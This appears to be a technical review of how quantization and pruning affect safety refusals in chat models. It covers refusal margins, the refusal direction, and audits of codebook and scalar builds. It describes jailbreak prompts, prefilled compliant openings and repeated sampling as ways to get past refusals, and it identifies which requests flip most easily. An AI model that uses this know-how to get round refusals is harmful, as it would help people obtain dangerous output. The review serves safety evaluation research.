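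None of Felicio's nine kinds of alteration uses a learned codebook, so applying the typical conversion for natural text to the 2-bit AQLM build is an extrapolation. If it holds, the build's KL of 0.134 would mean that about one top token in six had changed. Flips and total variation do seem to be nearly equal for most changes that act like random noise on the logits, though less so on source code for two newer models, where the ratio fell below one. In Khan and Tiwari's decision model, total variation tracked flips after rounding but not after layer removal.

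One of Felicio's results holds without any assumption about noise. If the top token changes at some position, the total variation there must be at least half the gap in probability between the original model's top two tokens. In the example, "I" leads "Here" by 89 percentage points, so no change with a total variation below 0.445 can displace it. Felicio checked this at 2.76 million positions where the top token changed and found no exception. Applying the bound requires the total variation at the position in question, which an average over a whole text doesn't provide.

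Models with similar flip rates can also differ widely in accuracy. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B by two methods that gave the same KL and nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems. One pruned model lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### How a few decisive tokens disappear in the average

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 in an evaluation text is harmful, that every reply is 200 tokens long, and that three tokens decide whether the model refuses. The decisive tokens are then

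3 / (200 × 1,000) = 0.0015% of positions

Suppose also that compression causes a KL divergence of 5 nats at each of those three tokens. In the example of "I" and "Here", this could mean that the probability of "I" had fallen from 94% to about 0.4%, with nearly all of the difference going to "Here". The three tokens would add only 0.000015 × 5 = 0.000075 nats to the average. The 4-bit Qwen build averaged 0.045 nats on web text, 600 times as much.

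Total variation has the same weakness. It can't exceed 1 at any position, so the three tokens could add at most 0.000015 to its average, and at most the same amount to the flip rate. If the average covered only the replies to harmful prompts, the same damage would add 0.075 nats to the mean KL. Even that is within the 0.045 to 0.090 measured for the Qwen build on ordinary text, where its accuracy hardly changed.

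## How a model decides to refuse

Premise 4 is that refusals consist of token choices with enough margin to survive compression. Whether this holds depends on which tokens determine refusal and how strongly training favours them. Most later work builds on two findings from 2024, that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply and that in many chat models it depends on a single direction in the internal activations.

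### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares chat models with their base models, which have had no safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The base models gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time for Llama-2 and 85.4% for Gemma. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with the first few words of a refusal, those rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2 and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the wording. Ordinary text that begins "I cannot" seldom goes on to comply, so safety training can produce refusals by changing little more than the opening.

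To check whether training works this way, they measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model, token by token, along prepared harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Their explanation is that people rarely write training examples that start to help and then refuse, and that in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. As the harmful opening already in a reply got longer, the chat models' chance of continuing harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%.

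These are old models, and later work shows that refusal need not be so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe text well into the reply. On the paper's own measure, suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still represent harmfulness internally while producing a harmful reply. This signal gets clearer as the reply goes on, but it appears mainly at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, not at the tokens of the reply itself. A model that writes out its reasoning before replying may also decide during that reasoning whether to refuse.

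Because several openings can lead to a refusal, the gap between the top two tokens can understate how firmly a model refuses. Suppose "I" has a logit of 12, "Sorry" 11.9 and "Here" 9. Compression could easily put "Sorry" ahead of "I", but the model would still refuse. A better measure is

refusal margin = log( P(openings that lead to a refusal) / P(openings that lead to an answer) )

which is about 3.6 here, although the top two tokens are only 0.1 apart. The gap can also mislead in the other direction, since "I" might continue as "I can help", in which case the decisive choice comes a token or two later.

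### One direction in the activations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the cause of refusal inside 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model they averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, at a point after the instruction and before the reply. The refusal direction is the difference:

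r = (average over harmful instructions) − (average over harmless instructions)

Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Suppressing the same component had the opposite effect and changed other abilities little. For a single prompt with activation x, the projection

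s = x · r / ‖r‖

therefore indicates how strongly the model is disposed to refuse.

Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful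 and harmless prompts in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. A single direction therefore seems a reasonable approximation for whether a model refuses, but not for how it words the refusal.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* describes the direction as the sum of sparse signals that differ across the model's components. The attention parts of the layers provide most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless content. Rounding errors in any contributing component can therefore change s.

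### Why refusals of overt requests should be robust

Safety training keeps strengthening a refusal after it has become the most likely reply. Suppose only two openings compete, with a margin of m in favour of refusal. The refusal has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the usual training loss is −log p. The gradient of this loss pushes m upwards with strength 1 − p, which is 0.5 at a tie, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. The push weakens but never reaches zero, so the requests most like the training examples should end up with wide margins. Those are mostly overt requests, which state a harmful aim plainly. The results of Qi and colleagues also support this, because the few tokens that decide a refusal are the ones that safety training changed most.

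Ferrara's results fit this account. The refusal rate on directly harmful requests was 98% at every level of compression. Some prompts could still have flipped in each direction between two builds, but each build failed to refuse only 2% of prompts, so at least 96% of prompts must have been refused by both. Ferrara measured refusals, not margins, so wide margins are an inference from this stability.

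The decision models in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* offer a rough guide to how wide a margin would have to be to keep a decision from flipping. If a model gives its top option probability p, the next best option has at most 1 − p, so the margin is at least log(p/(1 − p)). The table lists the most confident decision that each build of the smaller model flipped.

| Build | Original's confidence | Margin, at least |
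|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 66.3% | 0.7 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 86.7% | 1.9 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 94.1% | 2.8 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 96.9% | 3.4 |

When the original model has a 99.9% probability of opening with a refusal, the margin is 6.9, about twice the largest figure in the table. But choosing among named options differs from opening a reply, and chat models may have larger logit errors.

### Why other refusals should be fragile

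However well a model is trained, some requests must have narrow refusal margins. If someone rewords a request in small steps from plainly harmful to plainly harmless, the margin goes from positive to negative and passes close to zero along the way. Developers who train a model to refuse harmful requests and answer similar harmless ones deliberately place the boundary between refusing and answering among requests that look alike. Disguised requests, such as a harmful question presented as fiction, may also fall near the boundary because they differ from the overt examples in the training data. Since only a few tokens determine whether the model refuses, changing one of them can turn a refusal into an answer.

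Razan and Shivam (2026) tested refusals directly in "A first-order theory of decision flips under post-training quantization". According to Kaya's summary, they compared real 4-bit rounding with random weight noise and measured the margin at the first token of the reply. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model, as the margin condition would suggest. But the noise model predicted too few flips, as it also did for some of the judges that Shewale and colleagues tested.

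One possible reason is that rounding shifts many refusal margins in the same direction, whereas random noise shifts them in both directions. With a margin of 1 and a σ of 0.5, the noise formula gives a flip probability of 2.3%. If rounding also lowers every refusal margin by 0.5, the probability rises to 16%. Kaya's comparison of real and random errors supports this explanation, although in one of the two models that shifted, the shared shift was towards refusal.

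Kaya's data also show flips among disguised requests. Of 400 jailbreak prompts, which use tricks of wording to get past refusals, the original Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 180 and the 4-bit build fulfilled 139. Although the 4-bit build was more cautious overall, it fulfilled 13 of the roughly 220 prompts that the original had not, or about 6%, compared with a limit of about 2% for Ferrara's overt requests. Kaya also ran a test that supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which puts many replies close to the boundary. Even rounding to 8 bits then changed the outcome for 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, while the overall rates moved by about one point.

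Other decisions follow a similar pattern. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models for social bias. Up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased even though the overall score stayed the same. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, make a broader argument for fragility. Ordinary safety training lowers the loss at the exact trained weights, with no regard for what happens at nearby weights. They define a robustness gap as

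gap = (average safety loss after adding random noise to the weights) − (safety loss at the trained weights)

and argue that this gap can be large because the boundary between refusing and complying is sharp. Whether that matters for compression depends on the size of the noise. Since Kaya's random errors had little effect on average, 4-bit rounding may be too small a disturbance to cause a general collapse. It could still flip the weakest refusals.

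Sampling makes a modest loss of margin more serious. In the earlier example, the openings "Here" and "To" had a combined probability of 6.4%, so someone who sends the same request ten times would have a 48% chance of at least one compliant opening. Narrowing the margin from 3 to 2, as before, raises the combined probability to 14.2% and the chance over ten attempts to 78%.

### The refusal direction in compressed models

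Chhabra and Khalili also used the single-direction account to study compressed models. They recomputed the refusal direction in quantized and pruned copies of two Llama chat models and confirmed that it still controlled refusal in each copy. The table gives the cosine similarity between each recomputed direction and the original. LLM.int8() is an 8-bit quantization method, and magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights.

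| Compression | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Wanda pruning, calibrated on refusals | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Wanda pruning, calibrated without safety prompts | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | – |

Quantization left the refusal direction almost unchanged, and the most effective direction still came from the same layer and token position. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this is why quantized models are safer than pruned ones. However, they tested harmful requests only on the pruned models, so they rely on other studies for how quantized models behave.

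Their pruning results also give a reason to doubt that this similarity predicts behaviour. In both Llama models, the Wanda build calibrated without safety prompts had a direction closer to the original's than the build calibrated with them, but it failed more often under attack. The comparison is imperfect because pruning often changed which layer or token position gave the most effective direction, so some of the cosines are between vectors from different layers or positions.

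### Why an intact direction is not enough

Cosine similarity does not depend on length. Arditi and colleagues note that the length of r is the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If compression halved that distance without changing the direction of r, the cosine would still be 1.

The direction is also an average over many prompts, which conceals errors on single ones. Suppose compression adds an independent random error of size σ to each prompt's activation. Averaging over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts leaves an error in r of

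σ × √(1/128 + 1/128) = σ/8

so the activation for a particular request may be eight times as far off as the average direction suggests.

An error shared by all prompts disappears from r entirely, because it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. For example, suppose a model refuses whenever s is above 6, and that s is 10 for an overt request, 6.5 for a borderline one and 2 for a harmless one. If compression lowers every projection by 1, the direction is exactly the same, but the borderline request now scores 5.5 and gets an answer. The overt request scores 9 and still gets a refusal. Rounding the later layers could have the same effect without changing any projection, by raising the threshold from 6 to 7. (A real model has no explicit threshold. Later layers combine s with the rest of the activation to produce the logits.)

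Kaya measured these projections in small chat models and found that they did not reliably predict behaviour. In the test with a compliant opening, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B had a projection 0.80 lower than the original's and produced harmful continuations more often. A build with random errors lowered the projection by 0.66, and one in MXFP4, another 4-bit format, lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model more compliant. When the 4-bit build generated its own opening, its projection was 1.42 lower than the original's, but its compliance rate did not change significantly.

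The total size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect on refusal, because only part of the error lies along the refusal direction. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured that part for 3-bit compression of the stored working memory. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error had an average length of 131.7, of which 7.50 (about 6%) lay along the refusal direction. In Mistral-7B, the average length was 29.2, of which 0.91 (about 3%) lay along that direction. Two errors of equal length could therefore differ about twofold in how far they move a model towards or away from refusal.

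Other forms of compression can reduce refusals much more than they reduce general quality. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou also compressed the working memory and found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* examines methods that condense a long prompt into fewer vectors. These methods preserved the prompt's content well but weakened the activation along the refusal direction, and the models refused less often. Neither form of compression changes the weights, so these results are only indirect evidence about product quantization.

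A compressed model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally but fail to refuse the harmful ones. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats recognizing danger and refusing as separate things to measure, since either can survive without the other.

### Which refusals have enough margin

Under the noise formula, the margin must exceed about 3.1σ to keep the probability of a flip below one in a thousand. If σ is 0.5, the margin must exceed about 1.5, so the original model must open with a refusal at least 82% of the time. If σ is 1, the margin must exceed about 3.1, and the original model must open with a refusal at least 96% of the time. The true requirements are probably higher, because the noise model underpredicted flips in the tests by Razan and Shivam.

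Premise 4 is therefore likely to hold for most overt requests, which models refuse almost every time. It fails for some borderline and disguised requests, and for replies that have already begun to comply, because these include cases where the original model was close to answering. Even if a model refuses 98% of overt requests, some of those refusals may have narrow margins. Under sampling, no margin makes a refusal certain, because a compliant opening always has some probability.

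## Refusal measured in codebook-quantized models

Sending harmful requests to a compressed model and reading the replies tests the conclusion directly, whether or not the four premises hold. Two studies did this on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, but they used AQLM or QuIP#, which are related to plain product quantization and also use calibration data. Qiao and colleagues tested FASQ, which is plain product quantization, but they reported perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy, which do not measure refusal. There is therefore little direct evidence, and it comes from the related methods.

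### Safe replies under AQLM and QuIP#

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compressed the chat models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had safety training with reinforcement learning, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which they describe as unaligned. They applied AQLM at 2 bits and QuIP# at 2 and 4 bits. For comparison, they used two scalar methods at 4 bits, AWQ and QUIK. QUIK keeps the most sensitive weights at high precision.

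Their prompts came from XSafety, an existing benchmark with 2,800 English prompts covering 14 kinds of risk. They asked GPT-4o ten times per prompt how likely it would be to deflect or refuse, on a scale from 0 to 100, and dropped every prompt that averaged below 50. After a manual review, 1,067 prompts remained. The table gives the percentage of replies that another model, Gemma 2 27B, classified as safe. The last row is for a copy of Llama with the refusal direction removed, as Arditi and colleagues describe.

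| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.3 | – |

Every codebook build gave fewer safe replies than its unquantized original. The smallest loss, 4.0 points for AQLM on Llama, is more than three times its standard error of about 1.2 points, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it. These figures come from the first version of the paper. Ferrara describes the same paper as covering 66 quantized variants and finding that alignment degrades, so a later version evidently tests many more builds.

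Kharinaev and colleagues conclude that vector quantization is the safest choice at 2 bits, but they report 2-bit results only for AQLM and QuIP#, which both use codebooks. These results favour AQLM over QuIP#, but don't show that either is safer than scalar rounding at 2 bits.

At 2 bits, Mistral lost more than Llama under both AQLM (6.9 points versus 4.0) and QuIP# (14.7 versus 8.8). This would be expected if less safety training leaves narrower margins. At 4 bits, however, Llama lost more than Mistral under QuIP# (8.6 points versus 5.3), so the pattern is not consistent.

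The percentages also bound the number of flips. The original Llama gave 993 safe replies and the AQLM build gave 950, so at least 43 prompts went from a safe reply to one that the judge did not call safe. At most 117 did, because only 117 of the build's replies were not judged safe. Between 4% and 12% of the prompts that the original answered safely therefore no longer got a safe reply. For 2-bit QuIP# on Mistral, the minimum is 157 of 905, or 17%.

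### The puzzle of the 4-bit build

On Llama, the 4-bit and 2-bit QuIP# builds differ by only two safe replies out of 1,067, even though two extra bits per weight should cut the squared error to roughly a sixteenth. If the number of safe replies depended mainly on the size of the error, the 4-bit build should have been much closer to the original than the 2-bit build.

The 4-bit QuIP# build of Llama may simply have been faulty. Kharinaev and colleagues also tested it on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, where it scored 63.3%, compared with 73.9% for the original model and 72.5% for the AWQ build. On HotpotQA, which asks factual questions about supplied passages, the QuIP# build lost only 1.8 points. A fault could explain the SafetyBench result, but it would have to be an unusual fault to leave factual answers nearly intact.

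Measuring the layer output error of both QuIP# builds would help settle the question. If the 4-bit error was as large as the 2-bit error, the 4-bit build was defective and premise 1 failed. If the 4-bit error was much smaller, a small error did almost as much damage as a large one, which would be strong evidence against the whole inference. The paper reports no layer output errors, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

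General quality doesn't reliably predict safety in these builds either. On Mistral, 68.6% of the 2-bit QuIP# build's answers to HotpotQA contained the correct answer, compared with 67.9% for AQLM. The two builds were nearly tied, yet QuIP# gave 7.8 points fewer safe replies. (A separate measure of whether answers matched the passages did put AQLM slightly ahead.)

### Safe replies and refusals

A reply can be safe without being a refusal. The copy of Llama with its refusal direction removed still gave safe replies to 63.3% of the prompts, and to 83.3% of the original XSafety prompts. Many of the prompts evidently have answers that help the user without harming anyone. A reply can also count as unsafe for reasons that have little to do with refusal. For example, advice on marriage or investments is unsafe under the criteria for privacy and property.

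Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's score by 29.8 points, compared with 4.0 for 2-bit AQLM and 8.8 for 2-bit QuIP#. If all these losses came from failures to refuse, AQLM would have done about 14% as much damage as removing the refusal direction, and QuIP# about 30%. But the human ratings show that some of the losses came from other kinds of failure.

Five linguists rated every reply from four versions of Llama. "Garbled" here covers gibberish and repeated text.

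| Version of Llama | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 78.8% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| Refusal direction removed | 58.7% | 37.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The share of safe replies fell by 11.8 percentage points in the 2-bit QuIP# build, with unsafe replies accounting for 6.1 of those points and garbled replies for 5.6. A garbled reply neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with it. Among readable replies, the unsafe share still roughly doubled, from 7.4% to 14.4%.

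The linguists found a larger loss than the model judge did, 11.8 points against 8.8. The judge matched the human label on 92% of the examples where the raters agreed, which are presumably the easier ones. Agreement among the linguists was moderate, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They rated no AQLM build, no 4-bit QuIP# build and no version of Mistral, so those results come from the model judge alone. The judge's 8% error rate on the agreed examples is twice AQLM's loss on Llama. Errors that affect the original and compressed models equally would cancel, but the comparison with the linguists suggests that the judge was more lenient towards the compressed model.

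SafetyBench tests whether a model chooses the safe option, which is a poor guide to whether it will refuse. The copy of Llama without its refusal direction scored 73.9%, the same as the original, although it gave unsafe replies far more often. The AQLM build scored only 59.8% but kept most of its safe replies.

### AQLM from 8 bits down to 2

In *Q-resafe*, Chen and colleagues tested AQLM on plainly harmful requests from AdvBench. At 4 and 8 bits, the results depended heavily on the examples they used to tune the model. They also compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat to 2 bits using only ordinary conversations. The original model failed on 0.3% of the harmful requests.

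| Bits per weight | Failures with AQLM | Failures with LLM-QAT |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 16.9% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 36.9% |

LLM-QAT is a scalar method that trains the whole model while accounting for the rounding.

The tuning probably caused most of the failures at 8 bits, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which even slight fine-tuning weakened refusals. Lower precision more plausibly explains the further rise of 23 points between 8 and 2 bits, since the conversations stayed the same. Tuning may also have contributed to that rise, because it has more error to correct at 2 bits and so may change the model more.

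The damage does not seem specific to codebooks, since LLM-QAT, which does not use them, stayed within about three points of AQLM at every precision. Ordinary quality scores also barely reflected the damage. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a ten-point scale, the original model scored 6.65 and the 4-bit AQLM version scored 6.40.

These losses are far larger than those in the other AQLM test. At 2 bits, AQLM lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of safe replies by 4 percentage points, while Llama-2-7B-Chat went from almost no failures to failing on 40% of requests. If anything, Llama-2-7B-Chat should have lost less, because it was tested on overt requests, which should have the widest margins. The models, the tuning and the scoring all differ, and no experiment varies them one at a time. The tuning seems the most likely explanation, because it had already caused most of the failures at 8 bits.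 If so, the 40% figure is a poor estimate of the effect of codebook error alone, though it does show a risk of tuning, a step that many codebook methods include.

### A larger model that kept refusing

Ferrara found almost no change in refusals of direct harmful requests by builds of Qwen3.6-27B, which have more than three times as many weights as the models above. The requests come from StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful prompts.

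| Measured bits per weight | 16 | 5.24 | 2.79 | 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of direct harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Refusal of harmless but alarming requests | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |

The second row shows that the model did not keep its refusal rate on harmful requests simply by refusing more of everything. A second model, Gemma-4-31B, refused about 96% of the direct requests at both 4.90 and 2.22 bits.

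Ferrara does not present the 2.79-bit build as a codebook method, so it is safer to treat the result as evidence about low-bit builds in general. Ferrara describes the build, whose format is called IQ2_XXS, as a mixture of nine storage types from llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models. This mixture may have protected refusals. The feed-forward layers were stored at 2.14 bits, but attention was at 3.55 and the final matrix at 4.53. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* attributes most of the signal separating harmful from harmless content to attention, so the weights that matter most for refusal may have kept more precision than the 2.79-bit average.

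The 1.13-bit build holds all these parts at the same low precision, and it still refused 97.7% of the requests. But Ferrara calls it a separate model built end to end at low precision. Its refusal rate therefore shows that a model stored in about one bit per weight can refuse reliably, but not that rounding the original model's weights to that precision would preserve the original's refusals.

Ferrara's full grid of results also gives refusal rates only for the direct requests, although the study describes disguised versions as part of the test. Narrow margins should be most common among disguised requests, so the flat refusal rates cover only the easier requests.

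### Stereotypes that refusal tests miss

Ferrara also gave the builds open-ended requests, in eight languages, that could be answered with or without a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, found stereotypes in 23.8% of the Qwen builds' answers at 5.24 bits, 26.7% at 2.79 bits and 26.6% at 1.13 bits. A smaller judge from the Qwen family found them in only 4.2%, 5.3% and 7.8%. On a multiple-choice bias test, the same builds chose the unbiased answer about 97% of the time.

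The study describes quantized models as "measurably more biased", but it gives no stereotype rate for the 16-bit original, so these figures can't show that compression raised the rate. The comparison between builds is also uncertain, because the rate rose steadily under one judge but changed little after the first step under the other. A separate benchmark, in which models continue a biased text, gives somewhat better evidence. As the bit width fell from 5.24 to 2.79, the rate of biased continuations rose from 13.5% to 23.0% under Claude and from 3.5% to 21.9% under the smaller judge. A build can therefore change in ways that matter to users while every refusal figure stays the same.

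Ferrara explains the difference by margins. If noise in the margin doubles with each bit removed, the overall failure rate at b bits is

R(b) = ∫ ρ(m) Φ(−m/σ(b)) dm, with σ(b) proportional to 2^(−b)

where ρ is the distribution of margins over prompts. Keeping the flip probability fixed means keeping m/σ fixed, so a behaviour with half the margin needs one more bit. Going from 5.24 to 2.79 bits would make σ about 5.4 times as large. A refusal with a margin of 6σ before that change would be left with 1.1σ, and would flip about 14% of the time. Since the refusal rate did not move, most refusals must have had much wider margins than this, or the rule overstates the noise in these mixed-precision builds.

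A further result concerns methods that spend precision where calibration text needs it most. Let s_j be how strongly a margin depends on weight j, and H_j how sharply the loss on the calibration text responds to errors in that weight. Under an idealized allocation of bits, the variance of the change in the margin is

θ × Σ_j s_j² / H_j

where θ depends on the total number of bits. Suppose one behaviour depends on a weight with H = 100 and another depends equally strongly on a weight with H = 1. The typical change in the second behaviour's margin is then ten times as large. This is the concern behind premise 2, expressed in margins instead of output errors.

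Ferrara argues that calibration text covers refusals well but covers declining to stereotype poorly. The study did not measure this coverage. It infers poor coverage from the rise in stereotyping, which poor coverage is supposed to explain. With plain k-means, uneven calibration coverage would not be a source of unequal protection, though differences in margin would remain.

### Quantized attention caches

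Product quantization could also compress the attention cache, a model's stored working memory, because the cache consists of vectors. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* is a useful comparison, though it rounds individual numbers instead of using learned codebooks. It mainly measures the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance, which tests whether compression preserves refusals more directly than a safe-reply rate does.

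Refusal loss varied so much between models that a test on one would have been a poor guide to the others. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals. Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits, and Llama-3.1 lost 1.7% at 3 bits and 58.1% at 2 bits.

Part of the explanation is that channels share a scale in scalar formats. If one channel of the cache, meaning one coordinate of its vectors, ranges from −8 to 8, dividing that range into 15 equal steps makes each step about 1.07 wide. A channel that varies only between −0.5 and 0.5 then has at most two distinct values left, and if the model uses it to recognize harmful requests, most of that information is lost. Giving each channel its own scale removed 77% of the flips in Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer, and between 30% and 70% for the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Yi models.

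Product quantization has a similar advantage. It fits a separate codebook to each subspace, so large values in one pair of columns can't make the steps coarser for another pair. This gives some reason to expect fewer failures of this kind in both weights and caches. Within a subspace, however, k-means may still place its centroids far from an uncommon group of values that refusals depend on.

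## Why audits of other low-bit models disagree

Most tests of refusal in compressed models use scalar formats, so they are indirect evidence about codebooks. Their results disagree, sometimes for the same model. Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama-3.2-3B at about 4 bits with the same three methods. Kadadekar counted refusals of harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, and Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a companion to that audit, gives the counts for each build. Kaya counted how often each build complied with jailbreak prompts. The table shows the changes from the uncompressed model in percentage points, with other language models as judges.

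| Method | Refusals | Jailbreak prompts fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| AWQ | −22.7 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | −21.8 | −5.2 |

AWQ removed more than a fifth of the model's refusals in the first audit but made no significant difference in the second. One of the two GPTQ builds became more compliant, and the other became less compliant.

Other audits are just as divided. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Kaya, Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports little change at 4 bits, or increased refusal in some models. Prosvirnin and colleagues note that compression can weaken or strengthen refusal, and that the effect does not always grow steadily with compression. The audits differ in their models, formats, prompts and judges, and each build has its own rounding error.

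### Lost refusals behind steady quality scores

Kadadekar compared 51 combinations of model and format. The six models have between 1.2 and 7.6 billion weights and come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. Six of the combinations are baselines at 16 or 8 bits. Of the other 45, which are compressed, 34 use llama.cpp formats at about 2.5 to 8 bits, five use AWQ and six use GPTQ.

The audit looked for builds that refused less but would still pass an ordinary quality check. Kadadekar measured quality mainly by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. A build counted as a hidden danger if its BERTScore was at most 2 points below the baseline's but its refusal rate was at least 10 points lower. Nine builds met both conditions, with refusal rates 12 to 68 points below the baseline's. They included seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The other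 four also refused less, but their quality fell too, so a quality check might have caught them.

Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model, using 36 pairs of measures. For every pair, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This is only weak evidence that the relationship differs between models, because if quality and safety were unrelated, chance alone would make the six models disagree in sign on about 97% of pairs (1 − 2/2⁶). Even then, a quality score could not be used to check refusal.

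### Keyword counts and model judges

The falls of 12 to 68 percentage points were measured with a keyword classifier that looks for about 15 refusal phrases. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), which covers the same 51 combinations, also includes results from a model judge, Gemma 3 12B. The table compares the changes under the two methods, in percentage points, for seven of the nine hidden-danger builds. Q3_K_S and Q2_K are llama.cpp formats with about 3.5 and 2.5 bits per weight.

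| Build | BERTScore | Refusals, by keyword | Refusals, by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

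The judge also found large losses in the five AWQ and GPTQ builds, though the three largest shrank by 24 to 27 points. It found a fall of only 3.6 points for the two llama.cpp builds, below the 10-point threshold. Kadadekar reports that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of 11,470 labels and changed none of the hidden-danger classifications. Claude was stricter about harmful content wrapped in disclaimers, but it would have had to find a fall about three times as large as Gemma did to confirm the classification of the two llama.cpp builds.

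The remaining two builds are AWQ and GPTQ versions of Mistral-7B, whose refusal rates fell by 15.9 and 12.3 points when measured by keyword matching. But keyword matching is a poor measure of Mistral's refusals. At 8 bits, it counted 23.6% of the model's replies as refusals, while the judge counted 91.3%.

In some cases, whether an audit finds a failure depends on the judge. At Q2_K, Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 36.8% with the keyword classifier as judge, but only from 100% to 97.7% with Gemma. Compression can change the wording of a refusal, and the keyword classifier misses refusals in unfamiliar words. Gemma may have erred in the other direction by counting some garbled replies as refusals, because it had to label every reply as either a refusal or compliance.

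### Quality gains in the worst builds

The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B lost the most refusals, but they also scored higher on text quality than the uncompressed model. BERTScore rose by more than 8 points, and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, by 26 and 27 points. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits should not improve its scores that much.

Banterhearts attributes the gains in quality scores to compliance, on the theory that when a build stops refusing harmful prompts, its long, fluent replies score better than short refusals. But the quality scores come from a separate set of prompts, such as summaries, coding tasks and factual questions, so replies to harmful prompts could not have raised them.

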